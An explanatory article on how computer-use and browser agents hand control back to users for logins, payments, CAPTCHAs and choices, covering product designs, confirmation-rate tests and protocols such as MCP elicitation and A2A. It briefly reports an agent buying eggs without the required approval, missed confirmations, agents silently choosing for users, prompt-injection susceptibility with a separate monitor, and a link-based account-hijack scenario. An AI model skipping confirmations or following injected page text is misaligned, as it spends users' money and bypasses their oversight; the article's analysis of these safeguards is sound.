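# Handing control back to users mid-task in computer-use and browser agents

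## What a handoff is and how it proceeds

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or a desktop for a user. It receives a task in ordinary language, looks at the screen, and clicks, scrolls and types much as the user would. A browser agent does the same but stays inside a browser. The agent stops at steps that still require the user, such as entering a password or a code that a bank has sent to their phone. In a handoff, the agent passes control to the user during the task. In the hand-back, the user returns control to the agent, which then continues.

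In an invented example, Mara is writing a report at work and asks an agent to book her the cheapest train from Leeds to London on Friday morning. The railway's site requires her to log in. Two trains share the lowest fare of £38. The 8:10 is direct but non-refundable, and the 8:40 is refundable but requires a change. The site then requires a card payment, and Mara's bank sends a one-time code to her phone. The agent may stop four times in ten minutes, but only some of those stops need to be handoffs.

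### How the agent works

The language model in an agent controls the computer through an application. Anthropic's developer guide *Computer use tool* describes the process. The application sends the model the task, and the model returns a request, such as a left click at a point on the screen followed by a screenshot. The application performs the click, takes the screenshot and sends it back, and the model uses it to choose the next action. This repeats until the model returns text without requesting an action, or the application reaches its limit on rounds. Some browser agents read the page's text and controls instead of a screenshot or in addition to one.

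When OpenAI released Operator, its first such agent, it described the same cycle as perception, reasoning and action. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the cycle runs until the model decides that it has completed the task or needs the user. The text at the end of a run may therefore be a result or a request for help, and OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* labelled it a "final answer or handoff".

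The agent sees the page only through the screenshots the application sends, so it can't see what Mara does while she has the mouse until a new one arrives. This causes much of the difficulty of the hand-back.

The model can stop a task by returning a question instead of a click, or the application can stop it by refusing to perform a click the model has requested. OpenAI tells developers to put the check in the application because "the model's request to act is not user permission". Models now return several actions at a time, so one batch might fill in the card number, tick the box accepting the conditions and press Pay. Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to check before each action in the batch, since a batch can finish a multistep action before anyone has looked.

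### Handoffs, confirmations, questions and takeovers

A handoff differs from other forms of user involvement because the user performs the next step and controls the screen during it.

| Event | Who starts it | Who performs the next step | Who controls the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handoff | Agent | User | User, until the hand-back |
| Confirmation | Agent | Agent, if the user approves | Agent |
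| Clarifying question | Agent | Agent, using the answer | Agent |
| User-initiated takeover | User | User | User, until the hand-back |

Mara's card payment may require a confirmation or a handoff. If the site has her card on file, the agent can ask her to confirm ("Pay £38 for the 8:10?") and press the button itself once she agrees. If she has to type the card number and doesn't want the agent to have it, the agent has to hand her control of the browser. To confirm, she has to judge an action the agent has described. In a handoff, she also has to find her place on the page and carry out the step correctly.

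The choice between the two trains calls for a clarifying question. *VeriOS* (2025) presents a screenshot-based agent that follows a strict form of this mechanism. At every step, the agent first judges whether the situation is normal. If it is, the agent must act directly; otherwise, it must ask. In one example, the person tells the agent to click "CLOSE", and it finds and clicks the button. After any non-empty answer, the agent cannot ask another question as its next action. This rule prevents a string of questions, but it also forces the agent to act on a vague answer.

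Users also step in without being asked. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user assumes control of the page or of steps in the agent's work. In both cases, the system has to handle any action already under way. If Mara grabs the mouse just after the agent has pressed Reserve, the system has to abort the step, finish it or offer a way to undo it, and she needs to know which it did.

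The participants in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) stepped in when the agent clicked the wrong thing or got stuck in a loop, and sometimes just to help it through a complicated site. They also stepped in over preferences they had never stated. Someone who asked for toothpaste might not think about the brand until the agent picked one. In cases like this, the agent should have asked a clarifying question earlier. Because it didn't, the user had to be watching to catch the choice and take over.

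There are more than four possible controls. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven agents, discussed the resulting scheme with eight practitioners, and then tried it with 20 users while a researcher played the part of the agent. Besides stopping, pausing and taking over, the scheme includes returning to an earlier step and demonstration, in which the user performs an example for the agent to generalise from. The scheme covers what designers can offer, including some features that the researchers imagined and did not find in any product, so it doesn't show how often people use each control.

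Control of the screen is also less clearly divided in practice than in the table. *OpenGCUA* (2026) points out that on a person's own computer, the user and agent may share one pointer, keyboard and active window, and the user may keep working while the agent runs. Controlled tests usually avoid this problem by giving the agent its own machine.

### The stages of a handoff

A handoff begins with a trigger, a feature of the page or task that the agent or application recognises as a reason to stop. In Mara's case, the trigger is the login form. If neither the agent nor the application recognises the trigger, the rest of the handoff does not happen.

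The agent then asks the user to take over. Researchers who study automated driving call this signal a takeover request, and the term fits here too. OpenAI advises developers to let the agent finish all the safe work first and to interrupt only at the point of risk, with an explanation of the proposed action. In Mara's case, the agent would compare trains before asking her to log in, if the site allows that.

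Mara then has to notice the agent's message. Liang and colleagues distinguish users who monitor the agent from users who step away or do something else while it runs. A message inside the agent's window reaches only people who are looking at that window. *Calm Agent* (2026), a design for users whose main attention is elsewhere, shows the user the same view of the task whether the agent requests attention or the user checks in unprompted. For example, Mara may look in out of curiosity a minute before the agent needs her.

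Once Mara is back, she has to regain context. Driving researchers describe this stage using Endsley's concept of situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means for the task and what is likely to happen next. According to *When Context Dominates* (2026), a driver who takes over has to recover that awareness, interpret the request and physically re-engage with the controls. Mara's task is less demanding but has the same parts. She finds a bank page with an empty box for a code. To decide whether to enter it, she needs to know which train the agent chose, what it costs and that the code will complete the purchase, but the bank's page may show only an amount.

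Then Mara acts, and control returns to the agent. She may press a button or send a message to hand back control, or the system may have to work out from the page that she has finished. The last stage is resumption, in which the agent looks at the page again, works out what she changed and continues from there. The application has to keep the same browser open throughout. OpenAI warns developers that the conversation with the model and the browser session are separate, so continuing the conversation does not restore a login. If the application closed the browser after Mara typed her password, it would have to ask her for it again.

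A failure at any of these stages can ruin the booking, and the outcome alone rarely shows which stage failed. If Mara ends up without a ticket, the agent may have failed to ask, she may have seen the message only after the code expired, or the agent may have reloaded the page after she entered the code correctly.

### Why an agent stops

The agent may lack permission to act. The user may not want to share passwords or card numbers, and some acts, such as agreeing to a contract, may need the user's own consent. Companies and users set different rules about what an agent may do. OpenAI requires a handoff for the final step of a password change and for getting past a browser's safety warning, but lets the agent log in to a site without asking again if the user's first instruction clearly allowed it. Anthropic describes how a developer can give the model a username and password, and warns that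 logged-in applications raise the risk from prompt injection, in which text on a page tricks the model into following it as an instruction.

The agent may be unable to act, as when the code goes to Mara's phone, which the agent cannot see. Websites also use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to admit humans and keep programs out, but these are becoming a matter of permission as well as ability. OpenAI lists CAPTCHAs among the actions that need the user's confirmation, not among its required handoffs, which implies that the agent may solve the puzzle itself once the user agrees. As agents improve, more of these stops will depend on rules about who should perform the step rather than on what the agent can do.

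An agent may also stop because it does not know what the user wants. It may be allowed and able to buy either of the £38 tickets but have no basis for preferring one. This kind of stop is the easiest to omit, because the task runs smoothly without it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, gave four blind or low-vision people a browser agent for a week. The agent reported 484 tasks as complete. In 182 of them, more than a third, it had made a choice that the user had left open. In 107 of these, the instructions lacked details or used vague criteria such as "best". In the other 75, several options fitted equally well, such as sparkling waters at the same lowest price in different flavours. Interviews afterwards showed that in 95% of such situations the participants had not realised they had a choice.

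With only four participants and a GPT-4-generation agent, the study can't show how often this happens in current products, and a sighted user would have spotted some of the alternatives. But anyone who isn't watching the agent can miss them too, as Mara would if she never learned that a refundable ticket existed and so had no reason to complain.

The form of a stop also depends on the reason for it. If the agent is missing a preference, the user only has to answer a question, and the agent can keep control of the screen. The agent has to hand over control when a step requires a secret it must not see or a puzzle it cannot solve. If it can do the step but lacks permission, a confirmation may be enough.

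### The measures

Suppose the agent asks for the bank's code at 10:00:00. Mara comes back to the browser at 10:02:30 and types the first digit at 10:02:50. Her takeover time, from the request to her first deliberate input, is 2 minutes 50 seconds. Her resumption lag, from her return to her first action on the task, is 20 seconds. If the code expires at 10:05:00, her time budget, the time she has to act, is five minutes. A louder notification would shorten the wait before she returns, and a better summary of the booking would shorten the 20 seconds. She has another resumption lag when she goes back to her report and tries to remember what she was about to write.

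Speed is a poor measure of handoff quality. Mara could type the code within ten seconds and fail to see that the agent had picked Saturday. Errors after the handoff are therefore measured separately. They include wrong or overlooked steps by the user and mistakes by the agent after the hand-back, such as pressing Pay a second time. Similarly, in driving research, *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) assesses response efficiency, user experience and safety as separate dimensions of a takeover.

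Other measures concern the agent's decision to stop. These include missed pauses, where the agent continues when it should have asked, and unnecessary pauses, where it asks when it should have continued. Precision is the share of the agent's pauses that were needed, and recall is the share of needed pauses that the agent made.

For example, an agent might handle 20 bookings, 8 of which contain a point where it should ask the user. It pauses at that point in 6 of the 8 and carries on without asking in the other 2. It also pauses once in 4 of the 12 bookings that need no pause. Of its 10 pauses, 6 are correct, so its precision is 60%. It makes 6 of the 8 needed pauses, so its recall is 75%. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here about 67%.

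Neither recall nor precision is enough alone. If an agent stopped once in every booking, and at the right point whenever a booking needed a stop, its recall would be 100% but its precision only 40%. Mara would soon switch it off or approve everything without reading it.

Peng and colleagues mark the exact step at which the agent should pause. They count an earlier pause as unnecessary, even if the task does need one, and a later pause as missed. If one of the 2 misses above had been an early pause instead, precision would fall to 6/11 (about 55%) and recall would rise to 6/7 (about 86%), with the same number of correct pauses. Every miss also counts the same, whether the agent chose the wrong seat or spent the money.

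### Where the evidence comes from

Company documents and technical standards show what a system allows or requires, but not how people behave with it. Decision models can be used to calculate when asking is worthwhile, but someone has to supply the probabilities and decide how bad each outcome would be. Tests of agents compare their pauses with the steps that annotators marked, usually without a real user who might be busy or annoyed. Experiments with users, recordings of people sharing a browser with an agent, and interviews come closer to Mara's situation. Most of these studies are small and recent, and what people say about trust or control may differ from what they do.

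Driving research has measured handoffs far more. In conditionally automated driving, the car drives itself within set limits and prompts the driver to take over in situations beyond them. The handoff is thus part of the design, the request comes at a definite moment, and a mistake can injure someone. A simulator can repeat the same request for many drivers and record when each one steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) systematically reviews research on takeover time, time budget and takeover performance.

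The car, however, keeps moving while the driver works out what is going on. A booking page mostly stays as it was, though the code expires and the cheap seats may sell out. Experiments on interrupted work are often the closer comparison for a person who returns to a task that has stood still. In those experiments, people usually return to their own work, but Mara returns to a page that an agent has filled in.

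## How products hand over logins, payments and human checks

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 with a remote browser that the user could watch and take over at any point. *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes a "takeover mode" for logins, card details and CAPTCHAs. OpenAI trained the model to recognise these steps and ask the user to take control. According to the company, Operator did not collect or screenshot what the user entered during a takeover, so neither the password nor anything else the user did in that time reached the model.

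OpenAI also wanted Operator to ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. It did not always distinguish these confirmations from handoffs. Its technical announcement the same day listed entering login details and responding to CAPTCHAs among the actions for which the model asks for confirmation. The difference would determine whether Mara or the agent types her railway password.

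On sensitive sites such as email, Operator went into "watch mode", in which the agent kept control but the user had to stay and supervise. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the release, Operator paused automatically when the user became inactive or left the page. When the user returned, they could keep it paused or resume monitoring the task.

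*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* says that Operator stops taking screenshots in watch mode. OpenAI's documents describe that only for takeover mode, and their version is more plausible because an agent that still has to find the Send button needs to see the page. The paper's better criticism of watch mode is that a person can be present without paying attention. It compares this to Tesla's driver-assistance system, which requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel although their minds may wander. Operator could pause when Mara stopped using the page, but it could not detect whether she was reading it.

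Operator declined some tasks entirely instead of handing control back partway through. OpenAI trained it to refuse banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as those on job applications, so users had to do those tasks themselves.

### How often Operator asked before acting

OpenAI first ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday use, such as purchases and email management. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, 8 of which the user could have reversed within a few minutes. The other 5 were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication, and ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

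OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. But a confirmation only gives the user a chance to catch the mistake. If the agent asks "Shall I save this reminder?" without showing the date, the user may approve a reminder set for the wrong date.

The company then tested whether the model asked the user when its rules required it to. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, average recall was 92%, so the model failed to ask in about one in twelve of the cases where it should have. Recall doesn't measure how often the model asked needlessly.

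In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model behind Operator with one based on o3, a newer model that reasons at more length. OpenAI (2025) reported that the confirmation rate on the same evaluation had risen to 94%. ChatGPT agent succeeded Operator in July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gave scores for ChatGPT agent and both versions of Operator, but the Operator scores differed from those OpenAI had first published.

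| System | Recall in its own release document | Recall in the July 2025 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Operator with GPT-4o (January 2025) | 92% | 90.8% |
| Operator with o3 (May 2025) | 94% | 92.1% |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | 91.0% | 91.0% |

The two Operators' scores fell by one to two points between the two documents, about as much as the systems differ from each other. The table therefore gives little reason to think any of them was better at asking. OpenAI also warned that 91.0% was an underestimate, because many of the counted failures were false negatives.

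ChatGPT agent did better on the most serious actions. It asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of changes to permissions (such as who may open a shared document) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. OpenAI doesn't report how many cases these percentages are based on, so the true failure rate may be above zero even where the score is perfect. An agent that asks correctly in 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate close to 3%.

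In February 2025, within weeks of Operator's release, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that he had asked it to find cheap eggs and it had bought a dozen without asking him first, for about $31 with delivery. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard had failed. The model had broken a clear rule, since submitting an order was the company's own example of an action that needed approval.

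A handoff for card details is harder to skip. If the agent doesn't have Mara's card number, it can't pay until she types it, even if the model fails to follow its instructions to ask. If the shop has her card on file, the only remaining stop may be a confirmation that the model has to request. Saved cards and logins make an agent more convenient, but they also remove stops that don't depend on the model's judgement.

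### ChatGPT's cloud browser

ChatGPT agent kept the takeover feature from Operator. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the agent paused at a login, prompted the user to take over the browser from a menu, and captured no screenshots until the user returned control. It then tried to continue from where it had stopped, but sometimes had to set up the run again or ask for a second takeover. OpenAI did not count these login steps towards the user's monthly message allowance.

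OpenAI has since replaced ChatGPT agent with ChatGPT Work, a service for longer tasks that has a browser on a remote computer. At first, this cloud browser could not hand logins over to the user. According to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it worked only on public pages. If a site required a login or payment, the task stopped, and ChatGPT could return the page for the user to look at. Mara would have received a list of trains and booked one herself.

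In August OpenAI added a different way to log in. As OpenAI now describes it, ChatGPT pauses at a supported login page and shows the user a secure sign-in form. Before the form appears, a second model checks the request and the password's destination for signs of phishing. The user can check the site's address, preview the login form and open the live page. The username and password then go straight to the remote browser. OpenAI says that the model can't see them and that ChatGPT doesn't store them. The user may also have to enter a security code.

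This is only a partial handoff, because Mara supplies the secret but never has to operate the remote browser or find her place on the railway's page. The login then persists for later tasks until it expires or she clears it, so she may not see the form again for weeks. This is convenient, but her next booking will begin with the agent already logged in to her account.

The user still has to take over the whole browser when ChatGPT gets stuck. ChatGPT prompts the user to do this, and the user can also request a link to the browser at any time, on a phone or a computer. OpenAI assures users that the model can't see what they type into the secure form. Its help page includes no such assurance for the takeover link, although OpenAI gave one for takeover in ChatGPT agent.

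OpenAI doesn't describe a dedicated secure form for payments. ChatGPT asks for confirmation in the chat before it makes a payment or confirms a booking, and OpenAI tells users never to paste card details into the conversation. OpenAI also says that the cloud browser doesn't support every transaction and that users may have to take over or complete the last step themselves.

A separate setting controls which sites the agent may open. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits each new site. The user can instead let ChatGPT check the address and ask only if it seems unsafe, or allow every site, which OpenAI advises against. ChatGPT still asks for confirmation before a payment, even on a site it has permission to visit.

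Users no longer have to supervise the sensitive parts of a task, but the task stays paused if they don't answer the agent's request. OpenAI designed the cloud browser to work after the user has closed the computer or turned off the phone, and it states no limit on the wait. The railway and the bank have their own time limits, so Mara may come back to a ChatGPT task that is still waiting for a code that has expired. Watch mode, by contrast, stopped the agent as soon as the user left. ChatGPT agent still had it and switched it on for the rest of a run once the agent was inside an email or bank account, but OpenAI noted then that it might revisit the measure. OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser doesn't mention watch mode.

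The sign-in form and the takeover link were unreliable when a reviewer tried them in August 2026, the day after release, for MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. In Safari on a Mac, the feature did not work for him at all. Some sites blocked the login, and at other times ChatGPT asked him to take over but the screen had frozen or no login panel appeared. On an iPhone, he logged in to one simple site through the form. On another site, he took over to solve a CAPTCHA, passed it after several attempts, and ChatGPT then collected the data he wanted. This was one person's experience of a new feature, but the frozen screens show that an agent can ask for help at the right moment and still leave the user unable to give it.

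In July, OpenAI listed a known issue on iPhones and iPads in which a task could appear paused even after the user had approved an action. The final screenshot could also be blank when the task had succeeded, so OpenAI told users to check the result before trying again. A user who retried a purchase without checking might buy the same thing twice.

### Agents in the user's own browser

Many login handoffs are unnecessary when the agent works in a browser where the user has already signed in. OpenAI's browser, Atlas, offered such an agent from October 2025. The agent paused on some sites, such as those of banks, to make sure the user was watching. The user could also run it logged out, so it couldn't access accounts without specific approval. OpenAI closed Atlas in August 2026 and moved much of its function to an extension for Google's Chrome. International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades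 ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* reports that, with the right permissions, ChatGPT can now fill out forms and send messages in Chrome tabs on sites where the user is signed in. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the agent applies its own confirmations and lists of allowed and blocked sites in addition to Chrome's permissions.

The ChatGPT desktop app also has a browser. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the user and ChatGPT can see the same page in it, and ChatGPT can wait while the user signs in.

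Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension lets the user choose how often Claude stops to ask for approval. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In the manual mode of the newer side panel, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow it once, allow all actions on that site or refuse. In the older panel, Claude instead shows the user a plan to approve at the start, then works within it and checks again before sensitive steps.

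The automatic mode is the default in the newer panel. Claude reviews each action for safety and blocks those it judges unsafe. When it blocks an action, it looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, it goes back to asking before every step. Anthropic advises people to watch closely and review what Claude does, or to consider the manual mode, when the work involves money, messages in the user's name or important files. In the last mode, Claude acts without asking for approval.

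The guide is inconsistent about the last mode. Anthropic writes that Claude "doesn't pause to ask" in this mode, but also that Claude needs explicit permission in every mode before it changes permission settings, grants authorisations or enters potentially sensitive information. A user can't tell from the guide which statement applies when Claude reaches a form with a date-of-birth field.

Claude in Chrome has a simpler rule for payments. Anthropic prohibits it from making purchases, handling sensitive card data or creating accounts, whatever permissions the user has given. Anthropic also prohibits it from bypassing bot checks. Claude could compare Mara's trains, but she would have to buy the ticket herself, even with her card on file. OpenAI would let ChatGPT press the buy button after she confirmed, which would save her some effort on every purchase but depends on ChatGPT asking every time.

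Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can use the same extension. Anthropic says that when Claude reaches a login page or a CAPTCHA, it pauses and asks the user to handle it in the visible Chrome window. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* describes an alternative for logins that uses the password manager 1Password and is in a test version for Macs. Claude requests the login, the user approves it with a fingerprint or another biometric check instead of typing anything, and 1Password fills in the password or one-time code without showing it to Claude.

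Claude can keep working while the user is in another tab, as long as Chrome is open. If the user turns on notifications, the extension sends an alert when Claude needs permission or finishes, and it can play a sound.

The table compares products from only two makers. Google has built its Gemini assistant into Chrome, and other companies sell AI browsers and extensions.

| Product | What triggers a stop | Who controls the screen | What the model cannot see | If nobody answers |
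|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (retired) | Login, card details, CAPTCHA; an order or email before it goes out | User during takeover, otherwise agent | Anything the user types during takeover | On sensitive sites, the agent pauses when the user is inactive or leaves |
| ChatGPT agent (retired) | Login; a purchase or email before it goes out | User during takeover, otherwise agent | Passwords and other sensitive data the user types during takeover | On sensitive sites, the agent pauses when the user is inactive or leaves |
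| ChatGPT cloud browser | New site, login, consequential action, or agent stuck | Agent, unless the user opens the takeover link | Username and password from the secure form | The task stays paused |
| Claude in Chrome | Depends on the mode; login pages and CAPTCHAs when used with Claude Code | User and agent share the Chrome window | Password or code that 1Password fills in | The step waits; an alert if the user has turned notifications on |

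### Before typing a password

Whenever an agent has opened a login page, the user should check the address before typing a password. The agent may have followed a link from a search result or an email, and a fake login page can look exactly like the real one. The user should compare the site's name, which comes just before the first single slash in the address, with the name of the service's own site. Neither a familiar logo nor the agent's confidence in asking for the login shows that the page is real.

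Web pages can still deceive the models that read them. When OpenAI tested Operator with o3 against prompt injections, the model was susceptible in 20% of cases, down from 23% for its predecessor. The 20% figure excludes OpenAI's main safeguard, a separate monitor that examined the screen and paused the agent if it found something suspicious. The model and the monitor have both changed since then, but OpenAI still warns users of the cloud browser that its safeguards don't eliminate every risk and tells them to check addresses and login previews themselves.

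A remote browser also removes the protection against phishing that many people get from a password manager without noticing. A password manager normally offers a saved password only on the site it belongs to, so it offers nothing on a fake page. The remote browser can't access the passwords saved in the user's own browser. If Mara types hers from memory, only her own attention and OpenAI's phishing check protect her from a fake page.

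### When the user interrupts an action

Users can interrupt an agent at any moment, but some products make this easier than others. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* describes several designs from the 22 agentic systems it examined. Operator's users took control by moving the pointer over the virtual browser, while ChatGPT agent's users chose the option from a menu. In Orca, a research browser, the user takes control by pointing at the agent's cursor. In Cocoa, a research tool for scientific work, the user assigns individual steps to the agent or to themselves with a switch. Such controls make products easier to use, but the paper still recommends that regulators protect them because developers might otherwise remove them for convenience or under market pressure.

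A control like this also needs a rule for actions in progress. Suppose Mara takes the mouse while the agent is entering 16 as the day of travel and has typed only the 1.

If the application aborts at once, it discards the remaining keystrokes and any later actions in the batch. Mara gets control immediately, but the form contains the wrong date. She may not notice, because the 1st is also a valid day.

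The application could finish the current step first. The field would then contain 16, and Mara would start from a page in a sensible state. But if she had taken the mouse to stop the agent from pressing Pay, the same rule would let the payment go through. An application that finishes steps therefore needs to treat typing in a field differently from submitting an order.

The application could also roll back by restoring the previous date, but only before the browser sends the form. Once the railway has received the order, closing the page or pressing the Back button doesn't cancel it. The application would have to use the railway's cancellation process, and the 8:10 ticket is non-refundable. The 5 serious errors in OpenAI's first test of Operator show how quickly an agent can reach this point in ordinary tasks.

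Whichever rule it follows, the application has to stop the agent's input before it gives Mara control, or both of them will be clicking on the same page. It should also show her the last action it completed. Sometimes it can't confirm whether an action went through, because it sent the click on Pay but the site had not yet replied. Mara should then check her bookings before she tries again. OpenAI's guides to ChatGPT agent and the cloud browser explain how users can take over, but not what happens to a click already in progress.

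### What the makers' documents leave out

Company documents describe how a product should behave but seldom report how often it behaves that way. OpenAI's confirmation figures are an exception, but they come from its own test sets and describe systems it has since retired. Its help page for the cloud browser gives no figures for missed confirmations, failed takeovers or users who return too late.

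The documents also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's page on ChatGPT agent begins with a notice that the product is no longer available, then lists the plans on which it is "currently available". The cloud browser went from refusing all logins to accepting them within about a month, while its name and the title of its help page stayed the same. A user who learned in July that ChatGPT stops at a login page would have been wrong by September, when it might already have been signed in.

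## Protocols and payment rules that require a person

An agent that books through a railway's web pages has to recognise the login form or payment step by itself. If the railway offers agents a direct software connection, its program can pause the booking and request what it needs. Mara then answers one question or opens one page, without having to operate the agent's browser. Several protocols, which are shared rules for the messages programs exchange, define how such a pause works. Payment law also requires some pauses, even if the agent's makers would prefer to leave them out.

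### Forms and secure pages in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to outside services, called servers, which offer the model tools such as a function that books a train. Through elicitation, a server can request something from the user during a tool call. MCP's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes. In form mode, the application shows the user a few fields. In URL mode, it sends the user to a web address.

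Suppose Mara's agent calls the railway's booking tool and the server finds two trains at £38. The server ends the call with a result labelled "input_required", a short message and a description of a form with the two trains as options. The application shows Mara the form and names the server that sent the request. She picks the 8:40. The application then sends the booking call again with her answer attached, and the server returns the booking.

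The July 2026 version introduced this retry. Before that, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, many developers kept a connection open and held the unfinished work in memory while the user decided, which some servers could not easily do. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the database company Supabase explains that it could not support elicitation because its server works without stored connections. Supabase now wants its tools to ask the user to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before they act.

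Mara can now take a phone call before she answers, but her answer may arrive too late if the call is long. The server puts the information it needs to continue into a block of data, which the application sends back unchanged with the retry. The Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) recommends that servers give this block a short expiry and tie it to the user and the original request. Those measures don't stop an application from sending the same answer twice, so a server that must act only once has to enforce that itself. A railway that omits the check could sell Mara two tickets.

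The form can contain text, numbers, yes/no boxes and lists of options. The server can supply default answers, which the application should fill in before showing the form. If the railway makes the non-refundable 8:10 the default, Mara may submit the form without noticing that she had a choice. She can edit the answers, decline the request or close the form. The server receives a different reply for each of the last two, so it can offer other trains if she declines and ask again later if she closes the form.

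Servers must not use forms for passwords, access tokens or payment credentials, because the application receives whatever the user enters. They have to use URL mode for these:

1. The railway's server returns a web address and a reason for the request.
2. The application shows Mara the full address and asks whether to open it. It may not load the page before she agrees.
3. Mara types her card number on the railway's page, which the application has to open in a way that lets neither it nor the model read the contents.
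4. The application retries the booking call, and the server checks whether she has finished.

The application's report that Mara accepted means only that she agreed to open the page. The previous version included a notice that the user had finished, but Model Context Protocol (2026) removed it, and the application now gets the outcome by retrying. The specification recommends a button that lets the user retry or cancel manually. Without one, Mara could enter her card details and return to an application that still appears to be waiting for them.

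The third step is harder with a browser agent, because if the application opened the card form in a tab the agent controls, the next screenshot could contain the card number. The form has to open somewhere the agent can't see, such as a separate window or Mara's phone. Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to editors, adapts the same rule to cover any language model on either side of the connection.

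Attackers can also use the link for fraud. The specification describes an attacker, Alice, who starts connecting an outside account, receives the link and tricks Bob into opening it. Bob logs in, believing that he is connecting his own account, and the server attaches his access to Alice's account. The server therefore has to check that the same person started the request and opened the link, usually through an existing login in that person's browser.

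All of this is optional for application makers. Developers download the main MCP software kits almost half a billion times a month, but that figure doesn't show how many applications support elicitation. A server must not send a request in a mode the application doesn't support, so if Mara's application supports only forms, the railway can't use MCP to send her to its secure page.

### Paused tasks in the Agent2Agent protocol

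MCP connects an agent to a tool, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. For example, Mara's assistant might ask a travel company's agent to make the booking. Google published A2A in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the first stable version to March 2026 and reports support from more than 150 organisations. The agents track delegated work as a task with a state, such as working, completed or failed. Two of the states are pauses, and Google Cloud's product documentation, *REST Resource*, includes both.

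"Input required" means the agent lacks information. In the specification's example, a client sends "Book me a flight". The other agent opens a task, sets it to "input required" and asks for the departure city and destination. The client replies "From San Francisco to New York" with the same task number, so the other agent can continue the same task. The exchange doesn't show whether a person or their assistant supplied the answer. If the travel company's agent asks which £38 train to book, Mara's assistant might choose for her without her ever learning of the question.

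"Authentication required" means the agent lacks permission or a credential. Suppose the travel company's agent needs access to Mara's railway account. It pauses the task with a message explaining what it needs, and her assistant passes the request to her. Mara logs in with the railway, and the resulting credential goes straight to the travel company's agent over a separate secure channel. A2A allows that agent to continue without waiting for a message from Mara's assistant. The assistant may therefore miss the restart, so under the specification, it should subscribe to updates or check the task regularly.

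The separate channel matters most when several agents form a chain. Each agent can pause its own task and pass the request up until it reaches someone who can decide. If the credential travelled back down in the messages, every agent along the chain could read it. Not all products follow this default. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy*, written for an earlier version of A2A, looks for the access token inside the message.

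Mara may also receive a request from an unfamiliar agent several steps removed from her own. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, argues that the approver needs to see both the original goal and the specific action. It also identifies a gap in A2A, which defines when an agent asks for permission but deliberately leaves open what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. The current draft forbids agents from treating the pause itself as permission or assuming that a credential for one step covers later messages. The railway and the agent's developers determine whether Mara's login also lets the agent change her seat next week.

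### A confirmation inside the web page

WebMCP would let an open web page offer tools to the agent in the user's browser. Mara's railway page could register a booking function, which the agent would call instead of clicking through the site. Before paying, the function would call `requestUserInteraction` with code that shows a confirmation box. Mara would answer on the railway's own page, and the function would then complete or abandon the purchase.

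The May 2026 draft of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* has only a placeholder for the steps a browser must follow for this call: "TODO: fill this out." The draft doesn't specify whether the browser brings the page to the front when Mara is in another tab, or how long the function waits. It also doesn't prevent the agent from pressing the confirmation button meant for Mara. The security and privacy section has only a heading.

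The Web Machine Learning Community Group states that WebMCP is not a standard of the W3C, the main standards body for the web, and is not on the way to becoming one. Browser makers can still try it, and InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* (2026) reported that Google was starting a trial in Chrome 149. In May, the group (2026) planned an early review with the W3C's accessibility, privacy and security groups, among others.

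### Filling a password the model never receives

These protocols help only where a service has adopted them. On an ordinary login page, a password manager can hide the password from the model, as 1Password does for Claude. When the agent requests a login, the manager looks for a saved one that matches the page's address and prompts Mara to approve its use. It then enters the username and password directly into the page and notifies the agent only that the form has been filled. The agent then presses the login button.

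This also restores the address check that Mara loses when she types a password into a remote browser from memory. But the page can still expose the secret to the agent. A password field shows dots in a screenshot, but an agent that reads the page's code may find the text behind them, and many sites display one-time codes as plain digits. The application has to hide those fields from the agent or stop it from looking at the page until the login is complete.

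After that, the agent has access to the account. A malicious page might trick it into canceling Mara's ticket, but the page can't steal the password from the model, which never had it.

### Why European checkouts ask for the buyer

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, banks and other payment providers must apply strong customer authentication when a customer makes an electronic payment. The customer must prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. Britain has its own version of the rule, which is why Mara's bank sends her a code.

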